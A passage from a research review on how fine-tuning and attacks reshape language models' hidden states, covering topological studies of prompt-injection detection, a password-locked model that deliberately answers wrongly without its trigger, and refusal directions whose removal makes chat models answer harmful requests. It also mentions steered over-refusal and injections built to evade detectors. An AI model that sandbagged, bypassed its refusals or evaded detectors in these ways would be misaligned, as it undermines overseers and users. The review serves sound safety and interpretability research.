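The graphs of offensive tweets show only the last layer at the end of fine-tuning. In *TopoBERT*, Rathore, Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT to identify the role of a preposition in its sentence, such as time or topic, and drew Mapper graphs of several layers at successive points during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, layers 9 and 12 each had one long chain of nodes with mixed roles and many isolated nodes. After 176 updates to the weights, both layers had separate chains in which most nodes contained a single role. Layer 1 looked much the same throughout. In the higher layers, most of the change happened early in fine-tuning.

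Rathore and colleagues also found that the average purity of the nodes in layer 9 had a correlation of 0.93 with the model's accuracy on unseen examples during training. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will be strongly correlated. In a more useful test, they found the training example nearest to each unseen example and used the purity of that training example's node to predict whether the model would answer the unseen example correctly. When this method predicted a correct answer, it was right more often than a baseline that always predicted one, but it missed some of the model's correct answers.

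Yan and colleagues used the same kind of task, with 57 roles and 4,872 annotated words, to trace individual groups from one Mapper graph to another. After two passes through the training data, one component in the last layer mixed two uses of "like", as in "it seems like it's healthier" and "I felt like I was in heaven", and the model's accuracy on that component was 64.5%. After six passes, the two uses were in separate components and accuracy was 100%. Other components merged. For example, one containing "since", "as" and "after" joined another containing "for", because the words had the same role.

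Regrouping by label was still incomplete after six passes. The words with the role "Identity" split from one component into three, one containing "as" and two containing "of". Yan and colleagues suggest that such splitting may be a sign of overfitting (learning details of the training data that don't generalise). It also shows that the particular word still mattered within a role.

In the same fine-tuned model, layer 3 grouped instances of the same word regardless of role. Layer 7 mostly separated the roles but split many of them across several components, and layer 12 brought these together. Part of this progression from word form to meaning would probably appear in the base model too, so separating the effect of training from that of depth would require the base model's graphs at the same layers. These examples were also selected, and Yan and colleagues note that their method for finding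 corresponding regions is meant for exploration and doesn't produce a single best match.

### The objection from classification

Nearly all of these models are small classifiers, and a classifier's last layer has to separate the labels. A simple classifier with two labels computes the log-odds of one of them as w·x + b, where x is the hidden state and w and b are learned. A confidence of 73% corresponds to log-odds of about 1, and 99.9% to about 6.9. To go from 73% to 99.9% confidence on both labels, the model must either make w longer or move the two classes about seven times as far apart along w. In the four-request example, a sixfold increase in one gap was enough to change every nearest neighbour.

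Regrouping in the last layer of a confident classifier is therefore close to a direct result of how it was trained. A model that writes text chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so its last layer has no single pair of labels to separate. The objection is less convincing for changes well below the last layer, such as those in layer 9 of BERT. ALBERT had sentiment clusters from layer 3 onwards, though its shared weights make it a special case.

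However, fine-tuning a model for classification doesn't always regroup its words by label. Durrani and colleagues found no label-based clusters for MNLI, a classification task. They suggest this is because each MNLI label depends on the relation between two sentences, which clusters of single words can't easily capture. A map of whole sentence pairs might look different.

A task without classes would be a better test. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, trained BERT to rate how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5. They sorted the hidden states of words into 27 clusters and subtracted each cluster's average from its members, which removes the differences in position between clusters. This raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.54 to 0.68 in the base model but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.80 in the fine-tuned model.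 The clusters' positions had therefore mostly interfered with measuring similarity before fine-tuning, but contained useful information afterward.

Rajaee and Pilehvar conclude that the original clusters, some of which reflected how common a word is, had faded. This suggests that regrouping doesn't require class labels. But the objection still partly applies, because the training directly adjusted the cosine similarity between sentences, so changing the map was the explicit goal.

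Kudrjashov, Zykova and colleagues (2025), in *The more polypersonal the better*, used the more general task of predicting hidden words. They invented a version of Russian in which verbs agree with their objects as well as their subjects, and trained an extra layer on top of a Russian BERT. Barcodes of ordinary and altered sentences differed much more after the extra layer than before. The model evidently represented the two grammars differently without labels to distinguish them. But barcodes don't identify neighbours, so this is only indirect evidence of regrouping.

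Fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken an existing grouping, depending on the task. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, fine-tuned CodeBERT, a version of BERT for computer code, and measured how well 350 clusters in its last layer matched categories of program syntax. The score was 0.72 before fine-tuning, 0.87 after training to label syntax, 0.61 after training to detect errors, and 0.49 after training to recognise the programming language.

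The last of these falls is partly an artefact. The score averages the share of clusters that match some syntax category and the share of categories that some cluster matches. Judging by the reported numbers, the list of categories grew from about 72 to about 165 for programming-language recognition, because that comparison included the categories of six languages. With the original number of categories, the score would have been about 0.57. The number of clusters that matched a category fell only from 328 to 295. Some syntactic grouping was still lost, but much less than the headline scores suggest.

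### Instruction-tuned models

There is less evidence about larger models that write text. Doimo and colleagues found that representations in the later layers of fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models cluster by answer, but answering multiple-choice questions is also a form of classification. Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow many kinds of requests, is a better test because it has no fixed set of labels.

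Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. Corresponding layers of the two models gave similar neighbours at all depths on web text, but the later layers differed on instructions. Merchant and colleagues saw a similar pattern in BERT, which changed more on text from the fine-tuning task than on Wikipedia. This partly reconciles the two views, because much of the evidence for a stable map comes from general text, while Durrani and colleagues and Rair and colleagues used text from the task itself. Fine-tuning may regroup the inputs it was meant to affect and leave most others with their old neighbours.

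We can't tell from the Gemma result what the new neighbours have in common. *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) offers a possible answer for models that process more than text. It found that clusters of instructions corresponded more closely to task type than to similarity of meaning, as measured by the adjusted Rand index (ARI). But instruction tuning may not have created that grouping, since *Patches of Nonlinearity* found a similar separation in base models. Settling this would require running the same clustering analysis on a model before and after tuning.

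The grouping also depends on which token the map is drawn from. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that in chat models, hidden states at the last token of a request cluster mainly by whether the request is harmful, while those at a token shortly afterwards cluster mainly by whether the model refuses it. A map drawn at the later token could therefore suggest that the model groups requests by its own response, even though hidden states at the earlier token group them mainly by harmfulness.

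Some descriptions of instruction tuning don't distinguish between moving representations and regrouping them. According to *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), Wu and colleagues (2024) showed that instruction tuning rotates the representations in feedforward layers towards the tasks that users ask for. If the rotation is the same for every input, it moves the representations without regrouping them.

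The most direct test would repeat the word-cluster comparison on a large model before and after instruction tuning, but the original method needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 250,000 hidden states. Memory use grows with the square of the number of states, so a million would need about 6,400 gigabytes. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, describe a less computationally demanding method that learns a fixed set of cluster centres. Its advantage over existing methods was clearest in models that generate text one token at a time, where this comparison is most needed.

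## The view that adversarial inputs simplify the shape of the map

Some researchers describe how adversarial inputs change the overall shape of the cloud formed by a model's hidden states. They think an attack pushes the model into an unusual mode in which its representations have less structure. If so, hidden states from attacked prompts should form a simpler shape than those from clean prompts, across different models and kinds of attack. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from Fay and colleagues, who measured shape using persistent homology.

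### Barcodes

Persistent homology records the clusters and holes in a cloud of points at every distance. The method starts with unlinked points at a distance of zero. As the distance grows, it links every pair of points no farther apart than that distance and fills in a triangle whenever all three sides are present. Clusters merge as links appear. A loop forms when links close a ring around an empty space, and it ends when triangles cover that space. The barcode has one bar for each cluster and each loop. The bar starts at the distance where the feature appears (its birth) and stops at the distance where it disappears (its death).

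These are the barcodes of the four requests about bank accounts and rose bushes:

| | Starting arrangement | After regrouping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distances at which clusters merge | 1, 1 and 4 | 4, 4 and 6 |
| Distance at which the loop forms | 4 | 6 |
| Distance at which the loop ends | 4.12 | 7.21 |

In the starting arrangement, each request is its own cluster until the distance reaches 1, when the two requests on each subject join. At 4, links between the subjects merge the two pairs and close a ring. At 4.12, the diagonals of the rectangle appear and triangles fill the ring. One cluster bar never ends, because all the points eventually belong to a single cluster.

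Shifting or rotating the cloud leaves the barcode unchanged, and moving the points slightly changes the bars only slightly. Barcodes also don't require the coordinates of two models to match, so they can be used to compare models with hidden states of different sizes. But doubling every distance doubles every birth, death and lifetime, while the number of bars stays the same. A barcode also doesn't record which input is which, so swapping the gap between subjects with the gap between aims would leave it identical, even though every request would have a new nearest neighbour.

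### Following features from layer to layer

An ordinary barcode describes a single layer. Zigzag persistence can link the layers because each point represents the same prompt in every layer. In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) linked each prompt to its k nearest neighbours at every layer. Between adjacent layers, they inserted a network of only what the two layers share. A cluster or loop continues into the next layer if it survives in this shared network. The length of a bar is then a number of layers instead of a range of distances.

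Suppose the four requests regroup between two layers, and k = 1. Both layers have two clusters, so the count doesn't change. But the first layer pairs the requests by subject and the second pairs them by aim, so the two layers have no links in common. Zigzag persistence therefore ends one of the two cluster bars and starts a new one. (The other bar continues because a network always has at least one cluster.)

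Gardinazzi and colleagues applied this to four open models with 32 layers each, mostly using sets of 500 sentences from film reviews and k = 4. They counted loops, which were far more common than separate clusters or higher-dimensional holes. In the early layers, many loops formed and soon disappeared. Loops that formed in the middle layers were the most likely to last. After that, fewer new loops formed and most of the old ones stayed, until the last two or three layers rearranged the prompts again. The effects of removing blocks of five layers fit this account. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, removing early layers brought accuracy close to guessing, while removing a block after the middle reduced it little.

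They illustrate the method by using twelve prompts to ask which month comes four months after a given one. In Mistral 7B, the hidden states for the name of the month formed a loop that lasted from layer 5 to layer 14. The hidden states for the last token, where the model is about to answer, formed a loop from layer 21 to layer 32. A loop is a natural shape for months, since December leads back to January.

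All of this concerns ordinary text in unmodified models. Zigzag persistence could also compare clean prompts with their attacked counterparts, or a model before and after fine-tuning, and would detect at least some regrouping. The evidence on attacks comes from ordinary barcodes, which cannot detect regrouping.

### Prompt injection in six models

Fay and colleagues used more than 62,000 prompts from *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to detect indirect prompt injections. Each prompt combines a user's request with a passage supposedly retrieved by the model. Half of the passages are clean, and half contain an injected task, such as writing code or answering a harmful question. They studied six models, ranging from 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters: Phi-3-mini, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Phi-3-medium, Mixtral and Llama 3 70B.

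A single barcode for all the prompts would take too much computation, so for each of five layers they drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 last-token hidden states from the clean prompts and 64 from the injected ones, and computed a barcode for each subsample. They then reduced each barcode to 41 statistics. Thirty-five are summaries, such as the mean and the quartiles, of five quantities: the distances at which clusters merge, and the births, deaths, lifetimes and birth-to-death ratios of loops. The other six are the number of bars, their total length and their entropy (a measure of how evenly the total length is divided among the bars), each calculated once for clusters and once for loops.

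Three differences between clean and injected prompts recurred in most models:

| Statistic | Under injection | Reported exceptions | Does doubling every distance change it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean distance at which clusters merge | Rises | None | Yes |
| Number of loops | Falls | Reverses at layer 32 of Phi-3-mini, and varies by layer in Llama 3 70B | No |
| Mean lifetime of loops | Rises | Reverses at layer 32 of Mixtral | Yes |

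In Mistral, injected prompts produced about 119 fewer loops than clean ones at layer 8 and 166 fewer at layer 32, but only four fewer at layer 1. In Phi-3-mini, they produced 136 more at layer 32. Fay and colleagues call the overall pattern "topological compression". The name is a little confusing because it refers to a drop in the number of separate features, while the hidden states of injected prompts are farther apart than those of clean prompts.

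The five layers were roughly 1, 8, 16, 24 and 32 in every model. Llama 3 70B, the biggest model, has 80 layers, so its barcodes cover less than half of its depth. This could be one reason why its loop counts show no clear trend, and it leaves the pattern's consistency across that model's layers largely untested.

### Groups of prompts and single prompts

Fay and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell clean barcodes from injected ones, using only statistics that weren't strongly correlated with each other (between four and nine per layer in Mistral). It classified all the test data correctly in all six models. For comparison, they trained three linear classifiers on the hidden states. In Mistral's first layer, these were 87%, 89% and 99.5% accurate, and from layer 8 onwards all three were at least 99.5% accurate. Fay and colleagues conclude that the barcode statistics generally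 do better, particularly in early layers.

The comparison is uneven, because the barcode classifier judges a group of 4,096 hidden states and the linear classifiers judge one at a time. Suppose the two classes differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in some quantity. A classifier using this quantity on single hidden states will be right about 52% of the time. The average over 4,096 independent hidden states has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so the same difference becomes 6.4 standard deviations and the classifier will be right more than 99.9% of the time. Barcode statistics are more complicated than averages, but they also vary less as the group grows. Perfect accuracy therefore shows that the two clouds differ reliably, but it indicates little about how large or important the difference is. However, Fay and colleagues describe the barcodes as complementary to linear methods and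 say that they care more about interpreting the difference than about the accuracy.

A second problem is that the training and test data share prompts. The 64 subsamples contain 262,144 hidden states, but each class has only 31,134 prompts, so the average prompt appears in more than eight subsamples. Fay and colleagues put 70% of the barcodes in the training set and 30% in the test set, but do not describe separating the prompts. If the subsamples were drawn at random, about 99.8% of the prompts used for any test barcode would also have been used for at least one training barcode.

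This overlap probably doesn't explain the result in later layers. In a separate check on Mistral, 30 subsamples of 100 hidden states per class were enough for perfect accuracy at layers 16 and 32. If those subsamples came from the full dataset, only about 7% of the prompts in a test subsample would also have been in the training data. Layer 1 needed at least 500 subsamples. So the difference in shape is very likely real for this dataset, at least beyond the first layer, but it's much less clear that the attacks cause it.

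### Other reasons for a different shape

The injected cloud may just be larger. Uniform scaling, which moves the points without changing the cloud's shape, would also make clusters merge later and loops last longer. Of the three main statistics, only the number of loops is unaffected by scaling, and it has the most serious exceptions.

Size seems to be only part of the explanation. Fay and colleagues also subtracted the hidden state for the user's request alone from the hidden state for the full prompt, and measured how much these differences vary in direction, which uniform scaling doesn't change. The differences varied more for injected prompts in the deeper layers of most models, which suggests that the injected prompts really are more diverse. In the middle layers of Llama 3 70B, the differences varied less for injected prompts.

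The entropy of the loops adds less evidence than it seems to, because it rises with the number of loops even if their lifetimes are no more even. For example, N loops with equal lifetimes have an entropy of ln N. Clean prompts usually had higher entropy, which Fay and colleagues interpret as loops with more even lifetimes. At layer 24 of Mistral, the entropy of clean prompts was 0.207 higher, but 23% more loops with the same spread of lifetimes would be enough to produce that difference.

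The most serious concern is that the clean and injected prompts seem to differ in length, source and repetition, any of which could change the shape of a cloud without an attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues write that the clean test prompts use texts from HotPotQA, whose examples typically have several paragraphs, and that they inserted all the injected tasks except the jailbreaks into passages from SQuAD. However, a summary table in the same study lists both datasets for the injected prompts, so the imbalance may be smaller. The part of SQuAD that they used has 1,204 passages. With about 31,000 injected prompts, each passage would appear about 25 times, while each clean text would apparently appear only twice.

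The injected tasks also make the prompts more varied. A clean prompt asks a question about a text, sometimes with a routine task such as summarising it. An injected prompt adds one of about 6,000 other requests, from programming problems to questions about violence. This variety very likely spreads the hidden states out. The same requests might well have a similar effect if the user wrote them instead of an attacker hiding them in the passage.

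The way Abdelnabi and colleagues recorded the hidden states probably makes this stronger. They wrapped each prompt in a template that asks the model to start by listing the requests it is about to carry out, and recorded the hidden state just before the list would begin. This is sensible for detecting injections, but it means the barcodes describe a model preparing to list its tasks rather than carry them out. When Abdelnabi and colleagues tried Mistral without the template, a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states looked more fragmented and noisy. Fay and colleagues could test how much the signature depends on the template by computing barcodes from hidden states recorded without it.

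### Executed, ignored and refused injections

A model may carry out an injected task, ignore it or refuse it. To compare these cases, Fay and colleagues used a second measure of shape. They took the same differences between the full prompt and the request alone, found the 30 nearest neighbours of each, and calculated how the variation among those neighbours is spread over directions. If λ₁ is the variance along the main direction and λ₂, λ₃ and so on are the variances along the others, the local dispersion ratio is

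(λ₂ + λ₃ + …) / λ₁

A high ratio means that the neighbours vary in many directions, and a low one means that they lie close to a line.

In the early layers, clean prompts had a higher ratio than injected ones. Around layer 16, the ratio for executed and ignored injections often rose above the clean level, while the ratio for refused injections typically fell below it. Fay and colleagues suggest that the model uses extra capacity to elaborate an injected task and stops doing so when it refuses.

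That explanation fits the executed and refused injections, but not the ignored ones, because a model has no obvious reason to elaborate a task it overlooks. Abdelnabi and colleagues also found that injections moved the hidden states by comparable amounts whether or not the model carried them out. Both results suggest that these measures mostly reflect whether the text contains an instruction, and less whether the model obeys it. The lower ratio for refusals is an exception, but the topic of the request could be responsible, since a model tends to refuse harmful requests and carry out harmless ones.

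The higher ratio in the middle layers also fits poorly with the idea of simplification, because neighbourhoods that vary in more directions are, if anything, more complex. This is consistent with the barcodes, since a cloud can have fewer loops overall and still vary more locally, but it means the shape is simpler only at the larger scale.

The dispersion results warrant caution for two reasons. Fay and colleagues chose 30 neighbours because that number produced the largest difference between clean and injected prompts, which tends to exaggerate the difference. As a check, they also pooled clean and injected prompts and split the pool at random into two balanced groups. They report systematic differences between these groups and take this as support for the measure. But two random halves of the same pool should differ only by chance, so a systematic difference looks more like a fault in the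 procedure.

### The shape of a single prompt's hidden states

In a third analysis, Fay and colleagues examined one prompt at a time. They treated each number in the hidden state as a neuron and plotted its value at one layer against its value at the next. In Mistral, this gives 4,096 points on a plane for each prompt. Because hidden states change gradually from layer to layer, most points lie near the diagonal, and those that stray from it create loops. The researchers measured complexity by adding up the lifetimes of all the loops, for 1,000 clean and 1,000 injected prompts.

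After the researchers rescaled the values at each layer to the same average and spread, clean prompts in Mistral began with the more complex pattern and became simpler with depth. Injected prompts did the opposite, and the two diverged clearly near layer 12. The difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the neurons so that they no longer matched between layers, so it depends on how particular neurons change. It also faded when they compared layers ten apart instead of adjacent ones.

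In Llama 3 8B, the complexity of injected prompts overtook that of clean prompts only around layer 15 or later. In Phi-3-mini, it never did before rescaling. Fay and colleagues describe this analysis and the barcodes of whole groups as converging evidence for compression. But in the deeper layers of Mistral, injected prompts have fewer loops in the barcodes and more complexity in this analysis. Both results can be correct because the analyses describe different objects, but it's hard to see the complexity result as confirming the barcode result. The complexity measure also depends on the model's axes, so a rotation could completely change it.

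Fay and colleagues propose that this analysis might help find the layers where attacks are most visible without knowing which prompts are attacks. Across layers, the variance of the complexity over all prompts, clean and injected together, correlated with the gap between the two classes at 0.78 in Mistral, 0.50 in Phi-3-mini and 0.93 in Llama 3 8B. Part of this correlation is automatic, however, because the total variance in an even mixture of two classes includes a quarter of the squared gap between their averages. If only 1% of prompts were attacks, which is closer to ordinary use, that contribution would be about 25 times smaller.

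### Evasive injections and the backdoor

To check whether the signature was specific to one dataset, Fay and colleagues tested injections from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which some entrants designed their attacks to evade the detector by Abdelnabi and colleagues. They used an AI model to write 100 clean counterparts and compared the barcodes of the two sets at layer 16 of Mistral. The attacks produced 4 loops and the clean texts 12, and the loops from the attacks formed at larger distances.

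These numbers are less convincing than they look. The clean barcode had 64 cluster bars and the attack barcode had 50. Every point starts as its own cluster, so the attack cloud seems to have contained fewer distinct points, and fewer points generally form fewer loops, and form them at larger distances. The mean distance at which clusters merge fell from 55.4 to 51.7, although it had risen in the main experiment. Fay and colleagues attribute the fall to a few clusters that merged very early, and point out that the median rose. The loops also don't appear to have lasted longer, since the gap between their median birth and median death shrank from 2.2 to 1.3.

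The backdoor experiment is a harder test because the attack works differently. For the two models that underperform without a password, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Fay and colleagues used 3,347 questions modelled on a test of hazardous knowledge. Each question appeared twice, once with the password and the correct answer, and once with no password and a wrong answer. The comparison leaves out the base models, so we can't use it to learn how fine-tuning changed the shape of the cloud.

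The barcode classifier again made no mistakes, but the direction of the difference wasn't consistent. In all five layers of Llama, prompts without the password had fewer loops than prompts with it, and those loops formed at larger distances, as with the injected prompts in the main experiment. In Mistral, this was true only of the first two layers examined. From the third onwards, loops formed at larger distances in the prompts with the password, by 14.6 on average in the last layer. The number of loops barely differed there. The dataset is also small for this method. The main experiment used subsamples of 4,096, but this dataset has only 3,347 questions, so its subsamples must have been smaller or contained duplicates.

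It is unclear which condition should count as adversarial. Without the password, the input is an ordinary question and the model deliberately answers it wrong. With the password, the input contains a secret trigger and the model answers properly. The signature should appear with the password if it comes from unusual inputs, and without the password if it comes from bad behaviour. Llama fits the second prediction, but Mistral does not consistently fit either prediction across its layers. The claim that two very different attacks produce the same signature therefore depends mainly on Llama.

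## The view that the shift runs along a few directions

Some researchers think that attacks and harmful fine-tuning both shift a model's hidden states along a few directions. One direction might separate the requests a model refuses from those it answers, and another might correspond to a villainous persona. On this view, a jailbreak moves a harmful request along the refusal direction to where harmless requests usually lie, and most of the representational landscape stays the same. A few numbers could then summarise a change to 4,096 coordinates, and reversing the shift along those directions should reverse the change in behaviour.

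### How to find and test a direction

The usual method takes two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, averages the hidden states of each set at some layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

For the four requests about bank accounts and rose bushes, the harmful average is (2, 1) and the harmless average is (2, 0), so r is (0, 1), which lies along the harm coordinate. The subjects cancel out because each set has one request about each subject. If the harmful set had contained only the request to break into an account and the harmless set only the request to prune roses, r would have been (−4, 1), which mostly reflects the subject. A difference of means therefore isolates one feature only to the extent that the two sets match in other respects.

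To test whether the model uses the direction, researchers intervene on the hidden states while the model runs and watch what it writes. They can add the direction, which people usually call steering, or remove it:

Adding: x′ = x + αr

Removing: x′ = x − (x·r̂)r̂

Here α sets the strength and r̂ is r rescaled to length 1. Adding r to the request to open an account puts it exactly where the request to break into an account was. Removing r from all four requests makes the two requests on each subject coincide, so later layers can no longer tell harmful from harmless. These tests give causal evidence, which a classifier can't provide because it may detect a difference that the model doesn't use.

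### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, calculated a candidate direction for every layer and several token positions, and kept the one that worked best on separate validation prompts. Removing this direction at every layer made the models answer many harmful requests they had refused, and adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

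Removing the direction had small side effects. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. So the direction affects refusal much more than general ability, although it isn't perfectly specific to refusal.

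One direction also doesn't seem to control refusal in every context. With the direction removed, Llama 2 70B complied with 62.9% of harmful requests in one benchmark when it had no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), but with only 4.4% when it had its default one. Something other than this direction must have kept the model refusing in the second case. The Qwen models showed no such gap. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggests that its content alone doesn't explain the difference.

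Arditi and colleagues also studied an attack that uses an adversarial suffix, a string added to the end of a request. They ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests with one such suffix, with random suffixes of the same length, and with no suffix. The last token's hidden state stayed strongly aligned with the refusal direction when the suffix was random, but the alignment fell to about the level of harmless requests when the suffix was adversarial. The random suffixes show that extra text alone doesn't cause the drop, a control that many comparisons of attacked and clean prompts lack. With the adversarial suffix, the attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one suffix on one very small model.

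### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests, which the model refuses, with harmless ones. A direction that separates the two sets could represent either the harmfulness of the requests or the model's refusal, and the researchers say that theirs might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tries to separate harmfulness from refusal in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It takes a harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and a refusal direction from the last token before the answer. In Llama 2, the two directions have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness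 direction was much less effective at causing refusals.

In another test, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction can't simply be a push towards negative or positive replies, because it produced refusals in the ordinary setting and "Certainly" in this one. The refusal direction might be such a push, which would make it a fairly shallow signal.

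With two signals, one can ask where jailbreaks fall on each. The study scores a request's harmfulness by how much closer in angle its hidden state is to the average harmful request than to the average harmless one, averaged over all layers. The table shows how often prompts that the models wrongly answered still came out as harmful:

| Model | Adversarial suffix | Persuasive rewording | Jailbreak template | Plain harmful request |
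| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 54.6% |

Adversarial suffixes seem to suppress refusal while leaving the harmfulness signal intact. Persuasive rewording more often weakens the harmfulness signal too, perhaps because a request with a respectable justification does look less harmful. Different attacks therefore move prompts along different directions, not just along the refusal direction.

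The idea that models recognise harm and then fail to act on it only partly fits the last column. When Qwen2 answered a plain harmful request, its hidden states fell among those for harmless requests nearly half the time. The template figures also need to be compared with figures for harmless requests in the same templates, because an odd template could itself make a request look harmful.

The study then fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The model began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can change how a model responds to harmful requests without erasing the difference between them and harmless ones. However, the compliant answers came from the model itself, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that training on text that a model already assigns high probability tends to need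 smaller changes. Answers from another source might have changed the scores more.

The researchers report similar results for the refusal representation. If this means that refusal scores also stayed nearly constant while the model stopped refusing, it is a problem for the view, because fine-tuning would have changed the behaviour without moving requests along the direction that is supposed to control it. Later layers might respond differently to the same refusal signal, or training might act through directions that the score doesn't measure.

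### Cones and categories of refusal

Averaging over two sets of prompts always yields a single direction, so it can't show whether others would work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it produced refusals, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests but barely changed its answers to harmless ones.

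Removing the resulting directions had smaller side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the difference of means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing an optimised direction lowered it only to 51.4. Across the models tested, the loss was about 40% smaller on average with optimised directions. So part of the loss from removing the difference of means comes from other differences between the two sets of prompts.

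Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for sets of perpendicular vectors that each control refusal and whose sums, with any non-negative weights, also control it. The sums of two such vectors fill the quarter of a plane between them, and the sums of more fill a cone. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew. Among Qwen 2.5 models, larger ones supported higher-dimensional cones.

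Two perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. When the researchers removed an optimised direction perpendicular to the difference of means, the difference of means also weakened in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter test, in which removing either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions approximately passed this test. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together bypassed refusal more often than removing the difference of means.

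This rules out a single refusal direction fairly convincingly, but not a small number of them. Gemma 2 2B's hidden states have 2,304 dimensions, so even five directions span a tiny part of the space. It's less clear how many of them matter in ordinary use, because optimisation can find directions that affect refusal when manipulated directly but that ordinary prompts barely change. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that specially optimised text can suppress one of their independent directions, but it's unclear whether common jailbreaks do. They also trained all the directions on the same target answers, which may have made them more alike than they needed to be.

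In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference of means for each of 11 sets of prompts, grouped by the reason for refusing. The sets included hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks that the model can't perform. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of the directions increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, and the refusals differed mainly in wording. For example, directions from questions that treat the model as human produced refusals stressing that it isn't human.

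Some of this sameness is a ceiling effect, since at the reported strengths the models refused nearly everything. Joad and colleagues say that the trade-off was also similar at lower strengths, although the directions from non-safety prompts took effect more gradually. Removing directions separates them much better. This table shows the share of refused harmful prompts that each model answered after the removal:

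| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median of the 11 separate directions | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| Most effective of the 11 | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| One direction from a mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Geometry shows why adding and removing directions could differ so much in effect. Suppose that all 11 directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another. Each then has a similarity of about 0.74 with their average, so adding a large amount of any one also adds a lot of the component they share. But if a hidden state points along the average, removing one of the 11 directions still leaves about 67% of its length. Removing the average leaves nothing, which fits the much stronger effect of the mixed direction.

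The cosine similarities are harder to interpret. Ten of the 11 directions came from subtracting averages of harmless prompts drawn from the same pool. If A, B and C are unrelated vectors of equal length, A − C and B − C have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain C. The typical value of 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore about what unrelated sets of prompts would give, so the interventions are better evidence of a shared component. Joad and colleagues write that removing the main safety direction made safety-related refusals collapse, but in their results for Gemma, removing it changed the outcome for only 1.8% of the prompts the model had refused. The two tests may have used different mixtures of prompts.

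Joad and colleagues also broke refusal down into sparse autoencoder features. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger set was specific to particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers. So far, it seems most plausible that refusal has one shared component that largely determines whether the model refuses, and many smaller ones that affect how it refuses, which the refusal rate alone would not show.

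### Safety signals under rewording

Saglam and colleagues examined where attacked prompts lie relative to harmful and harmless ones, without intervening on the model. They found that harmful jailbreaks overlap with harmless prompts that have a similar framing. They also trained a small neural network on the final-layer hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. The network classified prompts as harmful or harmless and as direct or adversarial with 94% accuracy. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, it scored the harmful one higher about 98% of the time. The overlap is therefore only partial, and much of the information about harm survives the framing. But the network has six layers and can draw curved boundaries, so its accuracy doesn't show that the information lies along a few directions.

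In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues trained a small classifier at every layer of models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters to separate harmful from harmless prompts. They then reworded the harmful prompts in 16 ways, such as presenting them as fiction or role-play. The classifiers detected the original harmful prompts at most depths but missed the reworded ones in some layers. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, a framing placed before the request mostly caused misses in deeper layers, while one placed after it mostly caused misses in intermediate layers. No single layer's classifier detected every kind of rewording, so the researchers combined several layers into one detector.

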